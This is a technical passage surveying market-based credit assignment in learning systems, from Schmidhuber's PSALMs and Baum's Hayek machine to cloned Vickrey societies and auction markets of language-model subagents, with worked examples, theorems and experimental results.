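Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a stricter system in 1987, called Prototypical Self-referential Associating Learning Mechanisms, or PSALMs. Agents bid to carry out actions, and money enters only as external reward and leaves only through consumption. Their actions include building, connecting and modifying other agents and transferring credit, so the system is meant to learn how to assign credit as well as how to act. Kwee and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, call PSALMs the first systems to enforce credit conservation. They also acknowledge that in one version, PSALM3, agents could take money from others and use it for a while without helping the system. The later Hayek machine prevented this with strict property rights.

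Schmidhuber's neural bucket brigade of 1989 moved the payments into a neural network. The subagents are the connections between units, and their money is their own weight, or "weight substance". When a connection helps switch on a unit, it pays part of its weight to the connections that switched on its source unit one step earlier. External reward adds new weight. Wealthier connections have more influence over which unit becomes active next.

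### Synapses as traders

*Cortical prediction markets* (Balduzzi, 2014) models the brain's cortex as two levels of market. On the lower level, the traders are the synapses that carry signals into a neuron. The neuron fires if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. A synapse pays a cost to maintain its weight, and is paid when the neurons on both sides of it fire and something good follows.

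Let $m$ be the average, over all moments, of the utility that follows when both neurons fire, counting moments when they don't both fire as zero. If the set of inputs that make the neuron fire stays fixed, one version of the model gives a synapse of weight $w$ an expected profit of

$$w\,m - \frac{w^2}{2\eta},$$

leaving out a term that does not depend on $w$. The constant $\eta$ determines how cheap weight is. The profit is highest at $w = \eta m$. If both neurons fire 40% of the time and the average utility is then 0.5, $m$ is 0.2, and with $\eta = 2$ the best weight is 0.4. The weight therefore reveals what the synapse "expects", much as a price does in a belief market.

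Balduzzi's main theorem extends this to neurons whose firing changes with their weights. It shows that the payment scheme is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the most profitable weights are those that correctly encode expected utility. The theorem assumes that a small increase in weight never makes the neuron fire on inputs with very bad consequences. Even then, learning may stop at weights that are only locally best, because a neuron learns nothing about inputs that don't make it fire.

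On the upper level, the traders are neurons. Many of them, like rule A, help others earn rewards by firing but earn none directly. Such a neuron can't observe how much utility the downstream neurons obtain, so Balduzzi pays it according to the feedback signals it receives from them, which record how much those neurons use its output. But this payment isn't deducted from the downstream neurons, so credit is not conserved, and no neuron has a balance that limits its future influence.

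Balduzzi tested the idea on two small simulated networks, one that followed a moving target and one that turned an artificial eye towards an object. The first chose correctly 98% of the time and the second 95%. When only the final motor layer could learn, accuracy was still 95% and 93%, but the networks acted much less often. Correct actions per 1,000 time steps fell from 672 to 243 in the first network and from 207 to 80 in the second, so feedback payments mainly helped the earlier layers trigger a response.

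Schmidhuber and Balduzzi built the payments into their networks, and neither looked for payments inside an existing network trained in the usual way. Schmidhuber wrote the transfers of weight into the learning rule. Balduzzi started from standard simplified models of neurons, added the costs and the feedback payments, and described the result as a proof of principle.

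## What changes when subagents own the world in turn and can go bankrupt?

In the bucket brigade, a rule's bid rises automatically with its wealth, and a rule can share in a reward it did nothing to earn. Eric Baum changed both features in the Hayek machine, which he introduced in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996). Its subagents take turns owning "the world". The owner can act, collect any reward that follows, and sell ownership to another subagent. Subagents that lose money die, and rich ones have offspring.

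### Buying and selling the world

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, tested a version called Hayek3. Each subagent is a small computer program with a balance. In every auction, each subagent simulates its actions from the current state and estimates what the resulting state is worth. It bids that estimate, or its whole balance if that is less. The highest bidder pays the current owner, carries out its actions, collects any reward, and then receives the winning bid in the next auction.

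One of their test problems was Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars back and forth on a six-by-six grid until a marked car can leave. In one solution, the winning bids and a final reward of 13 give the following profits, before taxes:

| Auction | Winner | Bid paid | Income | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1052 | 6.749 | 7.369 | 0.620 |
| 2 | A1011 | 7.369 | 9.208 | 1.839 |
| 3 | A1006 | 9.208 | 13.741 | 4.533 |
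| 4 | A1198 | 13.741 | 13.853 | 0.112 |
| 5 | A1198 | 13.853 | 13 | −0.853 |

The bids rise as the puzzle gets closer to a solution. A1198 already owned the world before the fifth auction, so when it outbid the others it paid itself, which cost it nothing. On this puzzle it paid 13.741 in total and earned 13, a loss of 0.741, though it made a profit on other puzzles.

A subagent whose wealth exceeds ten times the standard starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself. It pays the copy's starting capital and later receives a tenth of the copy's profits plus a small fixed sum. All subagents pay a tiny tax on the instructions they execute. If a subagent has made a net loss over its lifetime, so that its wealth is below its starting capital, the system removes it even if it still has plenty of money, and returns what is left to its creator.

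### The case for each rule

Baum's argument assumes that every valuable thing belongs to some subagent, that all trades are voluntary, and that money is conserved when subagents pay each other. If subagents also accept only profitable trades, a newcomer can make money only by increasing what the whole system earns from the world. Baum compared this result to the first theorem of welfare economics, which describes when competitive markets are Pareto optimal, in a 1998 paper quoted in Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence* (2007).

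In the first example, the robot's charging subagent bought control for 4 and sold it for 7 to the cleaning subagent, which earned a reward of 9. Suppose a newcomer outbids the charging subagent by offering 5 and then runs the battery flat. No subagent will pay for the result, so the newcomer loses 5. To profit, it must produce a state that the next buyer values at more than 5, and that buyer can afford to pay only because of the reward for a clean floor.

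The argument holds exactly only if existing subagents already bid what the world is worth to them. A copy of the charging subagent that bid 5 and resold the world for 7 would profit by 2 without improving the robot. But each copy pushes the price closer to 7, and once the price reaches 7, a new subagent can profit only by improving the robot.

When the world has a single owner, it is clear who should receive the reward. This prevents the free-riding possible in Holland's system, where a rule could collect a payoff even if its action did harm. Baum and Durdanovic call this free-riding a tragedy of the commons, in which individuals overuse something that nobody owns.

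Trade is voluntary only if an owner can refuse to sell. In the Hayek machine, an owner refuses by outbidding everyone else. To test this rule, Baum and Durdanovic instead chose the winner at random, with probability proportional to its bid, as Stewart Wilson had proposed for a classifier system. An owner could then lose the world to a much lower bidder. With everything else unchanged, the system never solved problems with more than six blocks in the Blocks World test described below, and it made no progress on Rubik's cube.

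Breaking money conservation was just as harmful, though Baum and Durdanovic give fewer figures. When the tax on computation was too high, money drained away and the economy collapsed, leaving essentially random subagents. When money could enter without a reward, through outside starting capital or a programming error, for example, the subagents learned to exploit the source and stopped cooperating on the task.

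The market therefore has to begin with no money. A hand-written subagent called Seed, which has no wealth and never bids, creates random programs with zero starting capital. Once one of them earns a reward, starting capital equals the largest reward earned so far, and only subagents that have made money can reproduce.

To survive, a program must sell the world, on average, for more than it paid, so bids must rise along a chain of actions. A human programmer might give urgent rules high bids so that they act first, but those rules would go broke if lower-bidding rules followed them. Baum and Durdanovic say this is why an earlier version with a simpler language needed rewards for partial progress. In Hayek3, each program calculates its bid from the state of the world, so bids can rise as the work advances.

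### Copying a stack of blocks

Blocks World is an old test problem for planning programs. Baum and Durdanovic's version has four stacks of coloured blocks. The first is a template of $n$ blocks that the system cannot touch. The other three contain blocks of the same colours in a random arrangement, and the system has to rebuild the template on one of them, moving one block at a time, and then declare that it is done. A correct copy earns a reward of $n$. A wrong declaration earns nothing, as does a run of more than $10n\log_2 k$ actions, where $k$ is the number of colours. With 200 blocks and three colours, the limit is about 3,170 actions, and the system receives no reward before the end.

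Training started with one-block problems and moved to larger ones as the system improved. In the main experiments, the programs could call a function, NumCorrect, that counts how many blocks at the bottom of the copy match the template. The system learned to solve problems with 100-block templates almost every time. The best run, with three colours, solved almost 90% of problems with 200-block templates. Training took about a week on a 450 MHz computer.

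The population evolved a division of labour. Each subagent's bid was roughly

$$A \times \text{NumCorrect} + B,$$

with different values of $A$ and $B$ for different subagents. At the start, few blocks are correct, so all bids are low and a subagent with a large $B$ wins. These "cleaners" remove wrong blocks from the copy. About a thousand "stackers" then compete to add correct blocks. Each tries a different sequence of moves in simulation, and the one that would add the most usually bids highest. When the copy is complete, any further move would make it worse, so a "closer" wins and declares that it is done.

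NumCorrect makes the problem much easier, because every subagent can use it to measure how much progress a sequence of moves would make. Without it, the system evolved an approximation and solved problems whose templates had about 50 blocks. After Baum and Durdanovic added an instruction that chooses randomly between two pieces of code, the system consistently discovered the exact function. But the evolved version ran perhaps a hundred times slower than the built-in one, and after a week the system could reliably solve only 20-block problems.

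Other methods did far worse in the same researchers' tests. A neural network trained by temporal difference learning reached 4 blocks without NumCorrect and 8 with it, even though the researchers signaled when the copy was finished. Genetic programming, which breeds whole programs rather than using subagents that trade, solved at best 80% of four-block problems and 30% of five-block problems with the same help. A planning program by Jana Koehler had solved a related 100-block problem in 11 minutes, but it was given the goal, and all the blocks started separately on the table.

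The Hayek machine stopped improving when the next useful piece of code was too long to find by mutation. On Rubik's cube, one version plateaued after solving 80% of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns and 40% of those scrambled with 30. On Rush Hour, the best run could solve 9 of the 40 original puzzles at once, while genetic programming solved none. A system can use payments to identify useful subagents, but it needs another way to produce good candidates.

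Baum and Durdanovic tried to improve this step by letting subagents write new subagents and earn a share of their profits. After a week, the system did 30% to 50% better than a control version that discarded these new subagents and used random mutations instead. But the method was so slow that it did no better overall than the simpler design.

### One bit of memory

The Hayek machine chose its actions from the current state alone. Kwee and colleagues illustrate the limitation with directions to turn left at the first traffic light and right at the second. If the lights look the same, a traveller has to remember passing the first to know to turn right at the second.

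They tested this with a small maze with two starting points and food in the middle. The robot sees only whether there is a wall on each side, so two places on opposite sides of the food look identical, though it should go east from one and west from the other. The researchers added a one-bit memory that subagents could read and change. After about 1,000 attempts, the market learned to set the bit to 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so different subagents acted in the two places. The solution sometimes took one unnecessary step because the subagent for leaving the starting point required a particular memory value, though either would have worked.

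At one point there were more than 1,000 subagents, but only 8 remained at the end. All 8 bid 100, the full value of the reward, so they made no further profit from trading. Their wealth still varied widely. The subagent that took the last step to the food in every successful attempt had about 104, while one that moved east on the left side had about 951. Once prices had converged, differences in wealth reflected earlier profits more than current usefulness.

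Kwee and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the Blocks World results. They rebuilt Hayek4, a successor to Hayek3 whose subagents rewrite strings of symbols. Baum and Durdanovic had reported that it evolved five rules that could copy stacks of any height. When Kwee and colleagues installed those rules by hand, the system could copy stacks of height 30 within 1,000 problems. When it started from scratch, it typically stalled at height 5. Their version allowed only one rule per subagent, used a fixed reward and adjusted bids by temporal difference learning, so it was not an exact replication. The result is still evidence that the design is sensitive to such details, and they wrote that making it stable "still seems to remain an art".

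Even with the five good rules in place, progress slowed sharply when the researchers allowed subagents to have offspring. They suspected this happened because new subagents always bid slightly more than existing ones, and so kept taking control from rules that already worked.

### Language models with prompts and balances

Economy of Minds, the system built by Qi and colleagues, replaces the small programs with language-model prompts. It keeps the auctions, the payments and the rule about newcomers' bids. A subagent $a$ consists of four parts:

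$$a = (\phi_a, \pi_a, b_a, W_a).$$

The trigger $\phi_a$ is a prompt that asks the model whether the subagent should act in the current situation. The policy $\pi_a$ is a second prompt that determines what the subagent does. The bid $b_a$ is a fixed number, and $W_a$ is the subagent's wealth. All subagents use the same model, which does not change during training, so they differ only in their prompts, bids and wealth.

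At each step, the subagents whose triggers answer yes enter the auction, and the one with the highest bid acts. If subagent $i$ wins at step $t$ and receives reward $r_t$, and subagent $j$ won the step before, their balances change as follows:

$$W_i \leftarrow W_i - b_i + r_t, \qquad W_j \leftarrow W_j + b_i.$$

Unlike in the Hayek machine, a subagent can bid more money than it has, but it goes bankrupt if it doesn't earn the money back. When that happens during a task, the system removes the subagent, restores the other subagents' balances and runs the task again.

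Between tasks, the population changes in three stages:

1. Every subagent periodically pays a fixed rent.
2. The system removes subagents with negative wealth.
3. New subagents enter. Some are variations on rich subagents, which Qi and colleagues call exploitation. Others are amended versions of failed ones, which they call exploration.

A language model writes the new prompts. This addresses the main weakness of the Hayek machine, because a model shown how a subagent failed can propose a sensible correction, while random mutation usually doesn't produce one.

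Qi and colleagues give each new agent its own starting wealth and don't mention charging a parent for it. Baum's rules forbid this because it creates money. The replays and the rent may limit the damage, but Qi and colleagues don't test the effect of this choice in their experiments.

### Bids that never change

A newcomer receives its bid the first time its trigger answers yes. If $C$ is the set of other subagents competing at that moment, the bid is

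$$b_{\text{new}} = \max_{a \in C} b_a + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive amount. The newcomer therefore wins its first auction, and the system gets to test it at least once. Its bid then stays the same for as long as it survives.

Suppose that control in some situation is worth 10 to a competent subagent, counting both the reward and the next buyer's payment. The highest existing bid is 6, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and newcomers start with 5 coins. An incompetent newcomer whose actions are worth 2 bids 6.5, loses 4.5 each time it wins and goes bankrupt on its second win. A competent newcomer with the same bid gains 3.5 per win. Its offspring enter at 7, their offspring at 7.5, and so on up to 10. At 10.5, even a competent newcomer loses 0.5 per win and goes bankrupt on its eleventh.

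Qi and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let $V^*(x)$ be the most that control in situation $x$ could be worth to any subagent, and let $\beta_\infty(x)$ be the highest bid among subagents that go on winning there forever. Then

$$V^*(x) - \varepsilon_{\max} \le \beta_\infty(x) \le V^*(x),$$

where $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the largest possible value of $\varepsilon$. The proof assumes that the situation keeps recurring, that near-optimal newcomers keep appearing whenever bids are too low, and that a subagent's average payoff doesn't change over time. The last assumption is hard to satisfy, because the payoff includes the next winner's bid, which changes whenever the population does.

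Each subagent also makes the same bid in every situation that triggers it. If control is worth 10 to it in one situation and 2 in another, its bid must be wrong in at least one of them. Grefenstette's rule R6 caused the same problem in the bucket brigade. A narrower trigger can solve the problem, but only if the model writes one.

A more basic objection is that a subagent with a frozen bid does not pursue its own profit. If it bids 10 and its closest rival bids 6, it still pays 10, though 6.5 would have been enough. If the next buyer's price falls, it can't lower its bid to avoid a loss, so it keeps losing money until it goes bankrupt. Theorems about bidders who choose their best strategy therefore don't apply directly to these subagents. Gemp and colleagues instead let each subagent learn how much to bid. In their simulated news market, which had two competing publishers in each category,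 active participants made a profit and so had a reason to take part.

Qi and colleagues compared frozen bids with bids written by the language model, one constant bid for all subagents, and bids proportional to wealth. Frozen bids worked best, which Qi and colleagues note fits Baum's finding that adjustable bids can lead to speculative bubbles, in which prices rise well above what the task can repay.

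### Results on five tasks

Most of the experiments compare a market of restricted subagents with a "complete agent", a single model that has every tool and can work on the whole problem. On MATH, the market began with a planner, an executor and a verifier, each limited to short outputs. On the financial questions, each subagent could use only one of four tools. The scientific questions came from FrontierScience-Research, a set of open-ended problems. In the last two tasks, the markets designed efficient computations for an AI chip and improved a program that sends data between cloud data centres.

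| Task | Headline result | Mean, where given | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0% | 43.9% | 51.9%, complete agent |
| MATH, Gemma-2-9B | 45.1% | | 44.3%, complete agent |
| Financial research | 60.0% | 52.5% | 45.0%, complete agent |
| Scientific research | 20.0% | 8.5% | 5.0%, mean 1.8%, evolving complete agents |
| Chip design, energy × delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | | 43.1, complete agent |
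| Data transfer, cost in dollars (lower is better) | 657 | 673 | 930, evolutionary coding agent |

Several headline figures are best results, including the 57.0% for Llama on MATH. Qi and colleagues did not measure the complete agent's 51.9% themselves but used an officially published figure. They define only one of their mean accuracies, the one for the scientific questions, which covers all the versions of the population that they tested during training. If the MATH mean also includes early versions, it understates how well the final population performed. If it is an average over separate finished runs, a typical run did worse than the complete agent.

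The financial and scientific tests had only 20 questions each, so each question was worth 5 percentage points. On the financial test, the market scored 60.0%, about two questions more than the 50.0% scored both by a group of debating models and by complete agents that evolve and share experience. On the scientific test, the market's best result was about four correct answers, compared with one.

The last two tasks give stronger evidence. In chip design, the market's average across 24 problems was 9% better than the complete agent's and less than half of DOSA's 80.2. DOSA is a specialised search method. In the data-transfer task, the market's average cost over three attempts was 28% below the evolutionary coding agent's, and the market used 30 rounds instead of 300. Taking the best of many attempts by a group of models without a market gave a cost of 999.

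Qi and colleagues tested which parts of the design mattered by changing the money settings on MATH and removing components on the financial questions.

| Version | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, original settings | 43.9% | 57.0% |
| Rent 10 times higher | 41.8% | 47.0% |
| Reward 5 times lower | 39.0% | 44.0% |
| Reward 4 times higher | 40.9% | 47.0% |
| Financial research, full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
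| Without auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without varying rich subagents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without amending failed subagents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Large changes to rent and reward lowered the MATH mean by only 2 to 5 points. The best score fell by 10 points or more, but a single best score is a noisy measure. On the financial questions, a market that could not vary its rich subagents still had a best score of 60.0%, though its mean was far lower. Copying successful subagents therefore seems to have made good results more frequent without raising the best score much.

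The order of the training problems also mattered. On MATH, the market finished at about 57% when they went from easy to hard and about 47% when they went from hard to easy.

### How the population changed

On the scientific questions, descendants of one executor accounted for 9 of the 11 successful training tasks. The executor's original prompt had four general instructions about working through a derivation. After five generations, the prompt had eight, including counting equations against unknowns and substituting the answer back into the original equations. Physics problems led to the first changes, but the same checks later helped in chemistry and biology.

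As the executor learned to check its own work, other subagents had less to do. An early success took ten steps and went back and forth between the executor and the verifier. A later one took only three steps (planning, execution and answering). Verifiers were still available, but their triggers did not activate them. Qi and colleagues present this as a case study and do not claim that any particular instruction caused a particular success.

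They also tested whether a generalist with all the tools would take over the financial market. The generalist's line grew briefly but soon shrank back to a single subagent, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight members each. The generalist's prompt had filled with broad advice about every part of the job, whereas the specialists' prompts covered common mistakes in their own part. This is one experiment with one model, so a stronger generalist might do better.

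The comparisons do not show how much of the advantage comes from extra computation, since a market may call the model many times for each problem. In *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, John (2026) reports that the researchers plan to compare larger groups, stronger models and single models with more time to think, all with the same computing budget. The markets so far have had only 10 to 17 subagents.

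### Selling the world in pieces

In both the Hayek machine and Economy of Minds, whoever wins an auction buys the whole world. A subagent that only charges batteries still has to put a price on everything else in the house, and only one subagent can act at a time. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call this a "deep market" and propose a "wide market", in which subagents trade parts of the state separately. They write the state space as a sum of components,

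$$S = S_1 \oplus S_2 \oplus \cdots \oplus S_n,$$

and call each component a good. For a household robot, the goods might include battery charge, water and clean floor. Each subagent buys the goods it needs, turns them into others and sells the results, while other subagents do the same with their own goods.

A simple auction is no longer enough, because the value of one good can depend on another. Water is useless to a cleaning subagent without battery charge. The market needs a competitive equilibrium, which is a set of prices at which every good has an owner, no subagent pays more than its goods are worth to it, and each subagent has the bundle it likes best. Computing one is often intractable, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh assume that a method exists.

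Prices in a wide market resemble the signals that train neural networks. Suppose a cleaning subagent can turn $c$ units of charge and $w$ litres of water into $3c + 2w$ square metres of clean floor, which sells for 0.5 coins per square metre. One more unit of charge produces 3 more square metres, so the subagent can pay up to 1.5 coins for it. A litre of water is worth 1 coin. If a charging subagent produces 4 units of charge per minute at the dock, a minute there is worth 6 coins. In general, a subagent that turns inputs $x_i$ into outputs $y_j$ with prices $p_j$ should offer

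$$p_i = \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

for a small amount of input $i$.

This is the chain rule from calculus. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, uses it in the same way, starting with the error at the output and multiplying derivatives backwards to find how much each internal quantity affected the result. The market calculation starts with what the final consumers will pay. John Wentworth pointed out the similarity in 2018 for markets with a single chain of trades, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend it to many goods.

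They also prove that a deep market can reproduce the output of any fully connected neural network of a common type. The state is the set of numbers passing through the network, and each subagent applies the weights of one layer. In the proof, only subagents whose weights match the network's have money, so they win and carry out the same calculation. But the designer has to know the right weights in advance, and the theorem does not show that trading would find them.

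Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh expect markets to be more flexible than standard networks, because a hard problem could pass through more subagents than an easy one, while a standard network takes the same number of steps for both. They report no experiments and acknowledge that blindly trying out large numbers of subagents is less efficient than backpropagation, which calculates how to change every weight. One of their suggestions is to train each subagent by backpropagation and use the market only to change how the subagents connect.

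Dividing the world also weakens Baum's solution to the tragedy of the commons. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh require each action to affect only the goods its subagent owns. A cleaning subagent that splashed water on the charging dock would violate this condition, because it would damage another subagent's property without paying for it. If the robot can't observe the whole state, it may also be unclear which subagent owns which hidden parts of the world.

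For language models, they suggest selling the right to read parts of a shared text, so that payments would show which passages were useful. A buyer would need to read a passage to know its value, but would then have no reason to pay for it. Drawing on earlier work on information markets, they propose that the buyer send a second model to read the passage and place the bid. The system would then erase that model's memory of the passage.

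## When does auctioning control produce the best policy?

In the Hayek machine and Economy of Minds, bad bidders go broke and others take their place. Chang and colleagues (2020) instead let each subagent learn its own bids to increase its profit. They looked for payment rules under which this selfish bidding makes the whole agent act optimally. Each subagent has one fixed action, such as moving left, and learns only how much to bid for the right to take it in each state.

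If every subagent bid the Q-value of its action, the auction would always pick an action with the highest Q-value, and the agent would collect as much reward as it can. But the subagents don't know their Q-values at first, and they bid to make money, so the payment rule has to make the Q-value the most profitable bid.

### Truthful bidding over several steps

In a single Vickrey auction, a subagent's bid decides whether it wins but not what it pays, so its best bid is exactly what control is worth to it. In a sequence of auctions, that value depends on what the next buyer will pay. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, a follow-up to the 2020 paper, write the profit of a subagent $i$ that wins in state $s_t$ as

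$$U_i(s_t) = r_t + \gamma \max_k b_k(s_{t+1}) - \max_{j \neq i} b_j(s_t).$$

The winner pays the highest rival bid and receives the reward $r_t$ plus the winning bid from the next auction. Losers pay and receive nothing. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later income worth less.

We can find the correct bids by working backwards from the end of the task. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and cleaning the floor brings the household robot a reward of 9 and ends the task. The cleaning subagent bids 9. Charging the battery brings no reward, but the charging subagent can then sell control for 9, so it bids 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. A subagent that drives the robot to the charger bids 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. These bids are the discounted Q-values of the three actions. No subagent has to know the whole plan, because the next winning bid already reflects the value of everything that follows.

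Chang and colleagues proved in 2020 that these bids form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no subagent can gain by changing its bids while the others keep theirs. If the task has a limited number of steps, this is also the only equilibrium left after repeatedly ruling out weakly dominated strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. The theorem assumes that subagents can afford their bids. Gemp and colleagues point out that it also assumes they are myopic, maximizing only their profit from the current transaction.

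### Bad equilibria and learning

Honest bidding is not the only equilibrium. Suppose subagent A values control at 1 and subagent B values it at 2, but A bids 100 and B bids 0. A wins, pays nothing and gains 1. B could win only by bidding more than 100, and would then pay 100 for something worth 2. Neither can gain by changing its bid alone, so the agent can keep taking the worse action indefinitely. Both bids are weakly dominated, and a careful reasoner would avoid them. But a subagent that learns by trial and error changes its bid only if it finds that another bid earns more, and B never finds one.

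*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studied how learning programs bid in repeated second-price auctions. In one simulation, two programs valued the same item at 1 and 0.5. Both used multiplicative weights, a standard method that shifts probability towards bids that would have done well in the past. Neither could bid above its own value, which ruled out bids like A's 100. After a short initial phase, the program with the higher value always won, as it should, but it paid about 0.27 on average instead of 0.5. Once it had learned to bid above 0.5 every time, its rival always lost, and so did no better by bidding 0.5 than 0.1.

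*Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) extended this result to deterministic truthful auctions in general. The runner-up keeps underbidding if it learns no faster than the winner. If it learns faster, it reaches honest bids in many of these auctions, including the second-price auction. It also gets enough evidence to learn its correct bid if the bidders' values change randomly from round to round, or if the auction sometimes picks the lower bidder at random. A robot's subagents get some of this variety from the changing state of the house, but a subagent that loses every time in one particular state may never learn what to bid there.

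The outcome also depends on the learning method and on whether bidders can pay one another outside the auction. Aggarwal and colleagues describe experiments by other researchers in which bidders using Q-learning, which estimates Q-values from experience, did learn to bid honestly in second-price auctions but colluded in first-price ones. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) proves that the second-price auction is not stable when learning bidders can make such payments, since the bidder with the highest value may gain by using them to steer the others towards lower bids. The designer of a single agent can prevent this by allowing payments only through the auction.

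### Three payment rules

The price a winner pays and the income of the previous winner need not be the same. Chang and colleagues compared three rules in 2020:

- Under the bucket brigade, which Qi and colleagues also use, the buyer pays its own bid to the seller.
- Under the Vickrey rule, the buyer pays the second-highest bid but the seller receives the highest.
- Under the credit-conserving Vickrey rule, the buyer pays the second-highest bid and the seller receives the same amount.

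Suppose the two highest bidders value control at 1 and 0.5. The table shows the seller's income when both bid honestly and when they bid as multiplicative-weights programs did in Kolumbus and Nisan's work.

| Rule | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Seller's income, honest bids | Seller's income, learned bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | Highest bid | Highest bid | 1.00 | about 0.50 |
| Vickrey | Second-highest bid | Highest bid | 1.00 | about 0.75 |
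| Credit-conserving Vickrey | Second-highest bid | Second-highest bid | 0.50 | about 0.27 |

A bucket-brigade buyer that bids its true value makes no profit, so it learns to bid less. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation, the winning bid fell to about the runner-up's value. The Vickrey figure of 0.75 comes from their proof that the winner's bids end up spread evenly between the runner-up's value and the winner's own.

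With honest bids, the Vickrey rule gives the seller the right income but needs 0.5 from outside the market. The credit-conserving rule needs no outside money, but it underpays the seller whenever the top two bids differ.

### Market bubbles and clones

Outside money can keep bids high even when no reward justifies them. Suppose the floor is dirty and cleaning it would bring a reward of 5 and end the task. An idle subagent, whose action changes nothing, bids 10. It wins and pays the cleaning subagent's bid of 5. At the next step it bids 10 again, so it sells the unchanged house to itself for 10, which is worth 9 after discounting. It profits by 4 per step, and the floor stays dirty. A bid of 20 would earn it even more. Chang and colleagues call this kind of runaway valuation a market bubble.

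The remedy is to give each subagent a clone with the same action. If the idle subagent and its clone both bid 10, the winner pays 10 for something it can resell for only 9 in today's money. Their bids therefore fall until the cleaning subagent wins with a bid of 5. Idling for one step is then worth 4.5, which is its correct Q-value, since the robot can still clean the floor afterwards. If clones bid honestly, the top two bids are equal, so the buyer pays exactly what the seller receives and the Vickrey rule conserves credit. This system is called a cloned Vickrey society. In practice, each pair shares one set of learned parameters, which produces both bids.

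Chang and colleagues first tested the bids in the Market Bandit, a one-step task in which every action has a fixed reward, so the correct bids are known. The cloned Vickrey society's bids came closest to the correct ones. They designed two further tasks to bring out bubbles. In Chain, the only reward is at the far end of a row of states, and a society that does not conserve credit can get stuck moving back and forth before reaching it. In Duality, the best policy is to cycle between two states, but a society without clones can settle into repeating a useless action in one of them. The cloned society learned the best policy in both tasks.

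A conventional learner can also solve these small problems, but they show that learning subagents can reach the equilibrium, which the theorem alone does not guarantee.

### Adapting to a new task

The 2020 paper also tested choices larger than single moves. In Two Rooms, a grid world, each subagent controlled a pretrained skill that took several steps. After learning one task, the society moved to another that needed two of the same skills, and it adapted faster than a single policy choosing among the skills. In Mental Rotation, the society received rotated and shifted handwritten digits. It learned to combine two of six transformations so that a fixed image classifier could recognise the digit.

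The 2021 follow-up explains why such a society might adapt quickly. In its simplest example, the best sequence of actions is A, B, C, and the new task changes only the last action. The cloned Vickrey society adapted 13.9 times more efficiently than PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used method that trains one policy as a whole. The two had learned the original task at similar speeds. If the new last action earns the same reward as C did, control still sells for the same price after B, so the subagents for A and B can keep their old bids. Under PPO, a lower reward than expected at the end also changes the probabilities of the earlier, correct actions.

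Chang and colleagues prove that this kind of independence holds for certain methods that learn action values one step at a time, as long as the sequence of decisions contains no cycles. They also prove that it fails for all policy-gradient methods, including PPO. Auctions are therefore not the only way to get this benefit.

### A lone buyer

Gemp and colleagues adapted the 2020 design to markets of language models, where separate firms might own the subagents. In such a market, clones leave the winner no profit, so a firm has no reason to take part. It also has no reason to copy its own model and compete with itself.

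A simulated market for translation tested what happens without competition. Subagents passed a text from language to language, each translating between one pair, and the market earned $1 when the text reached the required language. Translating French to English cost $0.50 directly but only $0.02 through Spanish. The subagents learned what to bid from numerical codes for the task and the current language, and did not translate real text.

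With one translator for each language pair, a Spanish text had only one possible buyer. Under the bucket brigade, that buyer learned to bid almost nothing, so the translator that turned French into Spanish earned too little to cover its costs and went broke. Its exit left the previous seller with fewer buyers, so that seller's prices fell too, and the whole chain collapsed. The credit-conserving Vickrey rule failed in the same way, because with no second bid the buyer paid the seller nothing. The ordinary Vickrey rule kept the chain going, but only with a subsidy of $0.88 per Spanish text sold.

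Gemp and colleagues then added rivals whose costs differed by up to 50% from a base level. The rivals' costs were similar enough to push prices up but different enough for the cheaper one to make a profit. With two translators per language pair, the market recovered under the bucket brigade without subsidies and found the cheapest route.

Whether the auction produced the best policy depended on how the subagents learned to shade their bids, or bid less than control was worth to them. Mirror descent, which lowers a subagent's bid a little after a win and raises it a little after a loss, worked with two rivals, as did PPO. Thompson sampling failed with two rivals because it draws each bid at random around the estimated price needed to win. Even when that estimate is perfect, about half the bids are too low, and with so few bidders the lost sales often broke the chain. With four rivals per pair,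 all the methods succeeded.

### Markets of language models

The next experiments tested the bucket brigade on real language tasks. In the News Market, subagents searched four separate collections of documents about invented corporate scandals, and another kind of subagent wrote the answer. In HotpotQA, ten subagents each held one paragraph, and answering the question required only two of the paragraphs. The baseline was ReAct, in which a single model alternates between reasoning and using tools. All the subagents used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the cheaper of the two models in the table.

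| Method | News Market: success | News Market: cost per task | HotpotQA: success | HotpotQA: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 48.4% | 0.035¢ | 84.8% | 0.042¢ |
| ReAct, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.8% | 1.060¢ | 91.2% | 1.677¢ |
| Market trained with PPO | 40.0% | 0.053¢ | 58.0% | 0.292¢ |
| Market trained with mirror descent | 73.4% | 0.102¢ | 85.0% | 0.344¢ |

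In the News Market, the better market came within 5.4 percentage points of the more expensive model at about a tenth of the cost. On HotpotQA, it only matched the cheap model working alone and cost eight times as much as that model.

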